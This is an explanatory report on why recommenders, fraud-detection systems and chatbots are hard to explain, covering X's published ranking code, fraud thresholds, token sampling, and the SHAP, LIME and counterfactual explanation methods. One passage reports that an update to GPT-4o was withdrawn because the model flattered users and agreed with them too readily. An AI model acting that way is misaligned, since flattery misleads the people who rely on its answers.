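# Everyday black-box AI: recommendation autoplay, fraud detection and large language models, and the limits of explaining them

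## What a black box is, and three that people use every day

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but whose inner workings the observer cannot see or understand. The phrase spread from wartime radar research, where engineers cared about the signals entering and leaving a sealed component. In artificial intelligence, it now covers software that learned its behaviour from data. Three kinds are common in everyday life. Recommenders select and order the videos, posts or products a person sees. Fraud detection systems rate payments, accounts and insurance claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent. Large language models (LLMs) predict text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT.

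The first example is the video recommender. When a video ends, another starts a few seconds later without the viewer choosing it. The interface rule that does this, called autoplay, is easy to explain. It is harder to explain why this particular video came next. The viewer can guess from what they watched last week. An engineer with access to the logs could probably find the numbers that ranked this video above the other candidates, such as a prediction of how long this viewer would keep watching. But the engineer could say little about why that prediction was high beyond listing what went into it.

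When a card payment fails at a till, the shop assistant sees a short message that the bank declined it. If the card had expired or the account was empty, the bank can give the whole reason. If a fraud check stopped the payment, the helpline clerk may know only that. A fraud analyst at the bank can usually see the fraud score (a model's estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent), the threshold above which the bank refuses payments, and perhaps a short list of the inputs that most affected the score. How well such a list matches the model's actual calculation is much disputed.

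In the third case, someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together and gets an answer. Unlike the viewer and the shopper, this person can ask the system for its reasons. It will give some, but they are more output from the same model, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it produced the first answer. Even if the developer recorded every arithmetic operation behind that answer, nobody on its staff could turn the record into a complete account of why the model produced those words and not others.

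Chatbots have the clearest usage figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*). OpenAI's own summary, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), gives the same total. Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by late October (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*). That is a monthly count, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), so the two figures are not comparable. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month is included in Gemini's count but would be missing from most of ChatGPT's weekly counts.

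The 1.2 billion figure also may not be the number of individual people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* pointed to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academics. The footnote describes a method that counts logged-in users once per account and anonymous visitors once per browser cookie, so one person with two accounts can be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

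YouTube's revenue gives a rough idea of its scale. Sundar Pichai, who runs YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, said in the *Q4 earnings call* that YouTube's revenue from advertising and subscriptions in 2025 was more than 60 billion dollars. That figure doesn't show how much of the viewing came from recommendations and how much from people searching for something they already wanted. Fraud detection has no comparable audience figure, since nobody signs up for it. Anyone who pays by card probably passes through it, mostly without noticing, because an approved payment looks the same to the customer whether or not a model scored it.

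### Why knowing every number is not enough

A model, in the sense that matters here, is a mathematical function, learned from data, that turns an input into a score, a ranking or a text. Its parameters are the numbers inside it, and training is the procedure that sets them. An invented fraud model, small enough to fit on one line, has all the parts. Let *a* be the amount of a payment in euros. Let *n* be 1 if the cardholder has never used the shop before, and 0 otherwise. Let *f* be 1 if the shop is abroad, and 0 otherwise. Then:

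score = 0.0005 × *a* + 0.30 × *n* + 0.25 × *f*

The bank refuses any payment that scores above 0.70.

A training program, rather than anyone at the bank, set the parameters to 0.0005, 0.30 and 0.25. It started from arbitrary values and ran through a file of past payments, each labeled as legitimate or fraudulent. At each step it compared the score with the label and adjusted the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It went through the file repeatedly until the parameters barely changed. People at the bank chose the threshold of 0.70, which determined how many honest customers they would turn away for each fraud they caught.

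Anyone with a pencil can follow this model. It also meets a definition of interpretability that Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* takes from the technical literature, which requires that a well-informed person could consistently predict what the model will do. Real systems such as large language models, by contrast, have billions of parameters. Reading a billion of them at one per second would take almost 32 years, and someone who had read every parameter would still be no better at predicting the model's next output.

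The number of parameters is only part of the problem. In the small model, 0.25 can be understood by itself as the amount a foreign shop adds to the score. Chatbots and most large recommenders run on neural networks, in which a parameter typically multiplies a number that is already the result of many earlier multiplications. Its effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing at that moment, so people usually can't give a useful account of what one parameter is for. Mittelstadt therefore judges that a person can grasp a whole model only when it is fairly simple, with few inputs and few interactions between them.

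Some developers publish all of a language model's parameters for download, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat its calculations. Even so, researchers still disagree about why these models answer as they do. A usable definition of a black box therefore has to include systems whose workings an observer can inspect but not interpret, as well as those whose workings the observer cannot access.

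### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity, the property of being a black box. The paper's examples include credit card fraud detection, spam filters and search engines. The first source is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, because most people lack the specialist knowledge to read code or a formula even when they can see it. The third is machine learning itself and the scale at which it works, which prevent even specialists from understanding the system.

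The secrecy critique is older than the current chatbots. Its best-known statement is *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale, which covers search engines, finance and the scoring of people's reputations. Pasquale also uses "black box" in its other sense, a recording device. He argues that firms record people in great detail but disclose very little about what they do with the records, like observers behind a one-way mirror. In a review of the book, Alan Rubel asked whether the black boxes in these sectors have anything in common besides being obscure.

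Treating recommenders, fraud checks and chatbots as one kind of system can lead to conclusions that don't hold for all of them. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed a sample of highly cited research on AI in government and found that 41% of the papers drew conclusions more general than the system they had studied could support. Burrell's three sources of opacity are useful partly because the combination differs from one system to the next.

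Secrecy is strongest in fraud detection, where it has a justification beyond protecting trade secrets. A thief who knew the formula above would keep each purchase at an unfamiliar foreign shop to 300 euros, which scores exactly 0.70 and goes through. Complexity varies a lot from bank to bank. If a bank scores payments with a short formula, any competent analyst allowed to see it could understand it in an afternoon, so the system is opaque to customers almost entirely because it is secret. A bank's large learned model is both secret and complex. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that even in systems programmers wrote entirely by hand, thousands of interacting rules can exceed what a person can hold in mind.

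Large recommenders are both secret and complex. Companies guard their ranking systems from competitors and from people who want to push their own posts up the list, though some have published documents or code. Large language models are also complex, but how secret they are depends on the developer. If the company keeps the parameters private, outsiders can't examine them, and would struggle to understand them if they could. Publishing the parameters removes much of the secrecy (the training data often stays private) but leaves the model just as complex.

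Most users of all three systems lack the specialist knowledge to understand them. This is a limitation of the user more than of the system, so a journalist, a regulator or an expert witness can read the formula on the customer's behalf. Secrecy can also be remedied, at least in principle, because a court or a legislature can order a company to disclose how its system works. But disclosure doesn't make a billion parameters understandable. A good deal of confusion in public argument about "opening the black box" comes from proposing disclosure when the problem is complexity.

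### One refused payment, and ten thousand

Suppose a customer of the invented bank tries to spend 400 euros at a foreign shop they have never used. The amount adds 0.20 to the score, the unfamiliar shop 0.30 and the foreign location 0.25. The total is 0.75, so the bank refuses the payment.

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, or of how it works in general. This one refusal can be explained by listing the three contributions, of which the unfamiliar shop is the largest. It can also be explained by saying that a payment of 300 euros or less would have gone through. An explanation of the whole model is the formula and the threshold. Mittelstadt also distinguishes accounts of a single output from accounts of a model's general logic, and adds that an account of a single output need not be complete. One decisive input may be enough to make an output intelligible,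 even if the rest of the model is not understood. Explanations of single outputs are popular largely because they look achievable for models that nobody can understand as a whole.

You can explain the invented model by reading out its calculation. For a large model, someone has to construct an explanation afterwards with a separate method, and that explanation may not match what the model computed.

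An audit is a systematic check of how a system behaves over many cases, measured against a stated standard. Suppose the bank has promised to refuse no more than one honest payment in a hundred, and to keep any group of customers from faring more than twice as badly as the rest. An auditor takes 10,000 payments, of which 9,900 were honest and 100 fraudulent. The bank refused 280 of them. Eighty of those were frauds, and the other 200 were false positives, legitimate cases that the system wrongly flagged. The auditor then looks at whose they were (all of these figures are made up):

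| Honest payments by | Number | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with family abroad | 1,980 | 120 | 6.1% |
| All other customers | 7,920 | 80 | 1.0% |
| Everyone | 9,900 | 200 | 2.0% |

The bank has broken both promises. It refuses twice as many honest payments as it said it would, and customers with family abroad are six times as likely as other customers to have an honest payment refused.

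The explanation of the 400-euro refusal would not have revealed this. It was correct and complete, but the customer who received it could not tell whether the same thing happens to two people a year or two thousand a day. Even the whole formula would not have revealed it, because it contains no term for having family abroad. The gap appears only when the formula is applied to real customers, some of whom shop across borders much more than others. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a public benefits rule that turns down anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule is easy to understand and mentions neither sex nor children, but it may still discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave. Someone has to count outcomes to find out whether it does.

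The audit shows that 200 honest payments failed but not why, so it doesn't answer the customer's question either. The reason can't be worked out from the table, because quite different models could produce the same table. One bank's model might add points for a foreign shop, and another's might ignore the shop's location and add points for certain home postcodes, yet both could refuse payments at the same rates. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that indefinitely many internal structures of an electrical network can produce any given pattern of external behaviour. W. Ross Ashby, who devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to black boxes, held that everything an observer can learn from outside such a box is a reworking of the record of inputs and outputs. An auditor with a long enough record can predict a system well and still be wrong about how it works.

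Explaining an output also requires different materials from auditing. An explanation requires access to the model, or at least the ability to query it repeatedly with altered inputs. An auditor doesn't need that access but does need records of what the model did. Mittelstadt treats this as a separate requirement, traceability, since nobody can check a system's behaviour later unless someone stored the right data while it was running. The auditor also needs to know the truth about each case, which is hard to establish for refused payments. Cardholders usually complain when a bank approves a fraudulent payment, but when it refuses an honest one, its records may keep listing the attempt as prevented fraud. To find the 200 false positives, the auditor would have to contact customers or persuade the bank to let through a random sample of flagged payments and see which were fraudulent.

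The other two systems also raise questions about both single results and overall patterns. With autoplay, we can ask why this video came next for this viewer, or how often a certain sort of video comes next for thirteen-year-olds. With a chatbot, we can ask why it gave this answer about two medicines, or how many of its answers about medicines are wrong. How much either kind of question matters depends on the stakes. Mittelstadt accepts that how a model reached its result may be irrelevant where errors have little effect or where accuracy is the only concern. A card refused at a pharmacy in a foreign city can do much more harm than a dull video, which the viewer can skip with a click. The cardholder may want to know the reason for the refusal and to be assured that the bank does not do this mostly to people like them.

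These terms are often used more loosely than they are defined here. Many technical papers call a second, simpler model that imitates the first an "explanation". Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, which Mittelstadt summarises, lists six kinds of explanation, including the steps an organisation took to check that its decisions were fair and its system safe and accurate. By that definition, part of the audit above would count as an explanation. Keeping the terms separate makes it easier to notice when a company gives the public a reason when it should give a count, or the reverse.

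The following sections are organized by kind of evidence, because what anyone can know about these systems depends heavily on how they learned it. The report starts with company documents and published code, followed by mathematics and laboratory tests, experiments with people, outside audits, field experiments on live platforms, and official investigations. It then covers the law and the arguments over what people are owed.

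## What company documents and published code reveal

A recommender has to choose from millions of posts or videos in a fraction of a second, so it works in stages. X, formerly Twitter, has published more code for these stages than any other large social network. It has posted code on the software-sharing site GitHub for its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts the viewer follows with posts from strangers. X (2026) describes the whole sequence in the introductory file of the May 2026 version. When someone opens the feed, the system looks up whom they follow and what they have recently liked, replied to and shared. One program fetches recent posts from the followed accounts, and another searches the rest of the network for posts that might suit this viewer.

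The search compares lists of numbers. One neural network turns the viewer's history into a list, and a second turns every post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For example, using invented two-entry lists, a viewer at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.74. A post at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18, so the first post goes forward. Real lists are much longer, and their values come from training, so engineers don't assign a meaning such as football to any entry.

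Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and anything from accounts they have blocked. The remaining candidates go to a ranking model called Phoenix. It is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, which takes in a sequence of items and calculates how much each should affect the treatment of the others. For each post, Phoenix estimates the probability that this viewer will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. A short formula turns the estimates into a ranking:

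score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the actions

Training sets Phoenix's parameters, but people at the company choose the weights, and those choices can reverse an order. Take two invented posts and only two actions, liking and replying:

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if a like weighs 1 and a reply 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
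| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Post A ranks higher in the first case and post B in the second, although the viewer, the posts and the predictions are the same. The order flips when a reply counts more than twice as much as a like. If a feed fills up with posts that provoke replies, the cause may be a weight that someone chose in a settings file.

In 2016, Google engineers described YouTube's recommendation system as two neural networks. The first cut millions of videos down to hundreds, and the second ranked those by how long the viewer would probably watch.

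The autoplay rule starts the top item on the list. It needs no model, so a programmer can write it in a few lines and anyone can check it. But a learned model ranks the list, so understanding the rule isn't enough to predict what will play next. Autoplay also makes the top position matter more, because the video there starts unless the viewer stops it, whereas on an ordinary list it needs a click. Researchers have measured autoplay's effect by having Netflix users turn it off.

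### X's code from 2023 to December 2026

Twitter first published its recommendation code in March 2023. It said the system narrowed the field to about 1,500 candidate posts, then scored them with a neural network of about 48 million parameters. It also published the weights it gave to different kinds of engagement. In the list that Social Media Today printed, a like counted for 0.5, a retweet for 1, a reply for 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted for 75. Watching at least half of a video counted for 0.005.

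*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted that the published code still lacked the model's parameters, the full set of inputs and the data. It also valued a reply at 27 retweets, but in the printed list a reply is worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. The company may have changed the number between the two reports.

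Musk had promised regular updates and did not deliver them, as Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) noted.

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new algorithm within seven days, including all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks. X released the code on 20 January, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The next update in the repository's notes is dated 15 May.

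The code X published in January 2026 showed the stages and the formula, with the old ranking network replaced by a transformer adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's AI company xAI. X withheld the values of the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It also withheld the training data and the production model, which ranks real people's feeds. The company therefore disclosed less about what the feed rewards than it had in 2023.

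John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and objected to the impression that outsiders could use it for auditing or oversight, which he said they couldn't. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, complained that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model that the code needs. Gregor Wiedemann also mentions the missing data and model in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, but he is not surprised that X keeps such sensitive material to itself.

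Musk said in X's defence that no other social media company did anything similar, and that people could "at least" watch X "struggle to make it better". The comparison is fair, and the partial release let outsiders check some things, such as which negative reactions count against a post, but not how much those reactions count.

The May update addressed part of Lazzaroni's complaint. X added a script that runs the search and ranking from end to end, and a small trained version of Phoenix, so that outsiders could run the system without training anything first. The small model has two layers and isn't the production model, so a researcher can use it to learn how the parts fit together but not to reproduce anybody's feed. X also added the code that places advertisements among posts and a service called Grox that sorts posts by category and detects spam and rule violations, but it still didn't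 publish the weights.

In the same file, X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is an input that a model receives, and engineers used to design many of them by hand, such as a count of the viewer's recent replies to an author. Phoenix instead takes the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares and learns what matters in it. X presents this as a simplification, and it probably is for its engineers. But it makes rankings harder for anyone to understand, because a person can read a hand-designed feature and ask what happens when it changes. Thickstun thinks decisions are moving into networks that X's own engineers don't understand either.

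The claim also applies only to how the model judges relevance. People still choose the weights, the filters and some corrections made after the sum, as the next release showed.

TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase once staff had checked it for security holes, and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matched it. The release on 13 August fell short of that promise, but Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, put it at 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one. This time X also included the weights.

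Antipov (2026) listed the weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A like counts for 0.5, a repost for 1, following the author for 4, a reply for 5 and sharing the post by copying its link for 20. Among the negative actions, tapping "not interested" counts for −43.2 and reporting the post for −234. With the weights for likes and replies, the invented post A scores 0.10 and post B 0.22.

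Within a day, people had divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X's developers added a correction to the code. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take that action. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. By X's account, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the average chance of a like were 0.04, the average chance of a report would be under 0.00004, which would lower a post's score by less than 0.01 points. But if the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer would report post B, that alone would subtract 0.234 and push the post's score below zero.

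Lazzaroni made a related mistake about the older system when he told Engadget that it had scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares. The 2023 weights also applied to predicted probabilities. The 2026 system differs in the model that makes the predictions and the inputs it gets.

The August code also shows how scores are adjusted after the sum, and these rules can be understood without interpreting a neural network. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the repository with an AI's help, counts about sixty predictions per post and five later adjustments. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. When one author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and so on down to a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^*k*, where *k* is the number of that author's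 posts already placed. If post B comes from an account the viewer doesn't follow, its score falls from 0.22 to 0.165, still ahead of post A. If it is also that account's third post, its score falls to 0.072 and post A ranks higher. Another rule raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

A separate set of visibility rules can drop a post from strangers' feeds while leaving it in followers' feeds. This may account for some complaints about "shadowbanning", the suspicion that a platform quietly hides a person's posts. X began testing a page called Under the Hood, where some users can download a summary of the labels that its systems put on their account and posts over the past month. According to Social Media Today, Keith Coleman, the company's vice-president of product, also suggested that users paste the source code and their account data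 into any LLM to find out what affects their posts. An LLM could probably explain the discounts that way, but it could not recover the probabilities that the production model assigned.

That model stayed private in August. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists it among the omissions, along with the instructions given to Grox, the advertising auction, and several cut-off values that X had replaced with 9.99. Even the published weights can change within months. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick followed the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December and reported that it "costs more". The weight did grow in absolute terms, but the weight of a like grew proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" went from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

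Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and describes them as earning no points for predicted replies. The public code lacks a switch that would put this rule into effect, so Mick could only guess that it was active. Without outside reviewers of the sort Musk promised, people have to take X's word that any of the code on GitHub is the code it runs.

### Fraud detection: scores, thresholds and secrecy

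Banks and payment companies publish much less, although the general design is widely known. A card payment arrives as a short record of the amount, time, shop and card number. Software uses this record and the card's history to calculate features such as how many payments the card has made in the past hour, how far this shop is from the last one, and whether the customer's device is new. A model trained on past payments turns the features into a fraud score. Many systems use several hundred small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the card has made more than four payments in the past hour, and raises or lowers the score according to the results. A person can easily read a single tree but can't keep hundreds of them in mind at once.

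The invented bank described earlier had a single threshold, but real systems often have two. They approve payments below the lower one and refuse payments above the upper one. For payments in between, the bank asks the customer to confirm with a code or an app, or an analyst reviews the case.

The position of a threshold depends on what the bank thinks its mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and *c* the cost of refusing an honest customer. Approving costs *p* × *L* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. Refusing is therefore cheaper whenever

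*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

A bank that puts the cost of turning away an honest customer at 20 euros should refuse a 400-euro payment if the chance of fraud is above 4.8%. At a bank that puts the cost at 100 euros, the threshold is 20%. The first bank would therefore refuse a 400-euro payment with a 10% chance of fraud and the second would accept it, even if both used the same model. Nine out of ten people the first bank refused at that level of risk would be honest. A bank could publish this cost, *c*, without helping thieves, and customers would learn how much weight the bank gives to wrongly refusing them.

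A refused payment may have been stopped by a model or rule outside the bank. Card networks such as Visa score payments as they pass through and send the score to the bank, which may feed it into its own model. The company that processes payments for the shop may run another check, and the shop may have added rules, such as refusing all cards from certain countries. An analyst who looks up the reason for a refusal may find that the most important input was a score from another company's black-box model.

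Like X's recommendation system, newer fraud-detection systems rely less on hand-made features. A transformer can treat a card's payments like the words of a sentence and learn which sequences tend to precede fraud. Stripe, a large payment processor, announced a model of this kind in May 2025, trained on tens of billions of transactions. It turns each payment into a long list of numbers that other models can use. This helps detect "card testing", in which criminals make many small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work, because the pattern shows only across many payments. It also makes decisions harder for an analyst to explain, because a learned number isn't a reason they could give a customer, as "six payments in an hour" is.

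Operators keep the features, weights and thresholds secret because a thief who knew them could stay just under the limit, as with the 300-euro purchases at the invented bank. Criminals can still find a threshold by trial and error, and card testing is partly a way of doing this, but each failed attempt loses them a card or alerts the bank. A published rule would let them avoid those failures. People game feeds too, as X's new labels for reply-fishing posts suggest, but the worst result there is usually an irritating post, whereas payment fraud loses someone money.

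The risk that thieves will use the rules to avoid detection is a good argument against publishing them. It is a much weaker argument against showing them to a regulator or an auditor bound to confidentiality. It hardly applies to error rates, because a bank can disclose how many honest payments it refuses without helping thieves avoid detection.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model takes all the text so far and calculates a number, *z*, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A standard formula converts these numbers into probabilities:

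P(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / sum of exp(*zⱼ* / *T*) over all tokens *j*

*T*, called the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. Suppose that a user has asked about two medicines, that the answer so far reads "Taking these together is", and that only three tokens are possible (the values of *z* are invented):

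| Next token | *z* | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 2.0 | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| usually | 1.5 | 27% | 35% | 36% |
| not | 0.0 | 1% | 8% | 17% |

At a temperature of 1, about one answer in thirteen continues with "not". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so two answers that differ here may remain different from this point on. They don't necessarily contradict each other, since "not" could lead to "not recommended" or to "not known to cause problems". But the user sees only one answer, with no sign that another was possible.

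Chance is only one reason the same question gets different answers. The model's input includes the earlier conversation and, in many products, stored notes about the user and web search results, so two people who type the same words may be giving the model different text. Companies also replace models without changing the product's name. Even at a temperature close to zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, answers can vary. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the machine adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which occasionally change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks.

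A model trained only to continue text is a poor assistant, since it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers. Then they have it produce many answers and score these with human ratings, a second model that imitates such ratings, or automatic checks such as whether a program runs. They adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many current models also learn in this way to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

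The scoring of answers during training plays the same role as the weights on X, but its effect is stored in the model's parameters. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The explanation was useful because outsiders learned which objective had changed and in what direction. X can change the weight of a reply overnight by editing a number, but OpenAI had to restore an older version of the model because the effect of the scoring was in its parameters.

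The last layer is the system prompt, a text that the developer places in front of every conversation. It may include the date, a description of the available tools or instructions for handling questions about self-harm. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024. System prompts are the easiest part of a chatbot to read, and they resemble the fixed rules in X's code, such as the one that multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. But X's code applies that rule every time, while a system prompt is more input to the model, which usually but not always follows it.

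### From published rules to a single output

Suppose post B ranked first and the viewer wants to know why. X's August release shows that a predicted reply weighs ten times as much as a predicted like and that posts from strangers lose a quarter of their score. People at X made these decisions, so the public can dispute them and journalists can check whether X's statements match them. If X also disclosed the predicted probabilities, the viewer could calculate the scores by hand and see that post B won because the model put the chance of a reply at 0.04. The published code contains the procedure that produced the 0.04, but nothing a person would recognise as a reason for that number.

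Researchers who study the internal computation of language models are trying to answer the same question about the chatbot's 57% for "safe". A cardholder whose payment is refused has even less information, because the bank usually won't disclose the score, let alone the formula.

More code would not help much here. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that data matters much more, because a recommender chooses using patterns of behaviour in its training data. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. If so, the code X has published is less informative than the data it has withheld, which records what users read, liked and reported. Privacy is a decent reason to withhold that data. It is a less convincing reason for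 X's decisions, around the time of the 2023 release, to dismiss its algorithmic transparency team and largely close the data access that outside researchers had relied on. Researchers have had to run an experiment on X's users to find out how the feed affects them.

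## Explanations of scoring models: the mathematics and the laboratory tests

Nobody can find the reason for a large fraud model's score by reading its parameters. Several methods instead construct a reason from the scores the model gives to altered versions of the case. Researchers call these constructed reasons post-hoc explanations.

Take a second invented bank, whose model is too large to read. It blocks payments that score above 0.50, and it has just blocked a large payment from a phone the customer had never used before. An analyst runs four versions of the payment through the model:

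| | Known device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Large amount | 0.10 | 0.60 |

This table is enough to explain the decision because there are only two facts. Either fact alone barely raises the score, but together they push it over the threshold. A model with thirty yes-or-no inputs would need a table of more than a billion cells, so an explanation method has to compress it, and each method loses different information.

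### LIME: a simple formula around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The software makes many altered copies of a case, collects the model's score for each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple formula to the weighted scores, usually one that adds a fixed amount for each feature.

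For the blocked payment, suppose the original has a weight of 1, a copy with one fact changed has a weight of 1/4, and a copy with both changed has a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting formula adds 0.45 for the large amount and 0.41 for the new device. It gives the blocked payment 0.58, close to the model's 0.60, but it gives an ordinary payment −0.27, which is impossible for a score that runs from 0 to 1. LIME only requires the formula to hold near the case being explained, so this isn't a failure by its standard. The choice of weights is a bigger problem. If all four versions have equal weight, the formula adds 0.31 and 0.27 instead, and the analyst can't tell from the payment which weighting to choose.

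Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model's scores curve sharply even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful formula of this kind, and they suggest showing users how well the formula fits. Even a rough explanation can reveal that a model is bad, though. In their example, a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. More accuracy tests on the same collection would not have exposed this, because the test posts had the same pattern.

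### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier attempts to apply the rule to models and named their version SHAP. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the score and a baseline. The share of feature *i* is

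φᵢ = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score given only the features in *S*. In plainer terms, add the features one at a time, note how much each changes the score, and average the changes over every possible order. The blocked payment has two orders:

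| | Large amount adds | New device adds |
|---|---|---|
| Amount first | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Device first | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The shares sum to 0.58, which is the blocked payment's score of 0.60 minus the baseline of 0.02. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given choice of *v*, only Shapley values have three properties together: the shares add up in this way, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. They didn't prove that these are the properties a cardholder needs.

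A reader who sees "0.31 for the amount, 0.27 for the device" would naturally assume that a large amount from a known phone scores about 0.33, but the model scores it 0.10. The payment was blocked only because both facts were present, and nobody could work that out from the shares.

The same Shapley shares can also come from a model in which either fact alone is enough to block a payment. Suppose a second bank's model scores an ordinary payment at 0.02, a large amount alone at 0.55, a new device alone at 0.51 and the two together at 0.60. The shares are again 0.31 for the amount and 0.27 for the device, but this bank will still refuse the payment if the customer goes back to the old phone. Customers of the two banks could therefore receive the same explanation, although switching phones would help only the customer of the first bank.

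The shares also depend on the baseline. Here is the first customer's payment again, compared with different reference payments:

| Compared with | Baseline score | Large amount | New device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount, known device | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Large amount, known device | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary amount, new device | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0 |

If the payment went to a jeweller, whose customers always spend a lot, an analyst might reasonably compare it with other large payments and attribute everything to the device. All three rows are correct answers to different questions, and the reader can't tell which question an explanation answers unless it includes the baseline.

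The baseline is usually a set of past cases, called the background. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, tested how it affects explanations, using a public dataset of card transactions. They note that an all-black picture often serves as the baseline for images, but fraud detection has no such obvious choice. When they switched the background from normal payments to fraudulent ones, the explanations stayed fairly stable for simple models and changed more for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. This shows that the problem exists, but they compared explanations of a single transaction, which is little evidence of how common it is.

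SHAP also has to fill in values for the features it leaves out. The usual shortcut draws them from the background data as if the features were unrelated. The model may then have to score payments that could not exist, such as one marked as a card's first but with twelve others in the past hour. These scores affect the share SHAP assigns to each feature.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by telling people what would have had to be different to change it. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Formally, the explanation lists some variables with their actual values, other values for them, and the score the model would have returned with those other values if everything else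 had stayed the same. Ideally, the change described is the smallest that would alter the decision.

Either change alone would have let the blocked payment through. With a known device the score would have been 0.10, and with an ordinary amount it would have been 0.06. At the rival bank, both facts would have had to change. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish two models that have identical Shapley shares, and the bank can check each counterfactual by running the altered payment through the model once.

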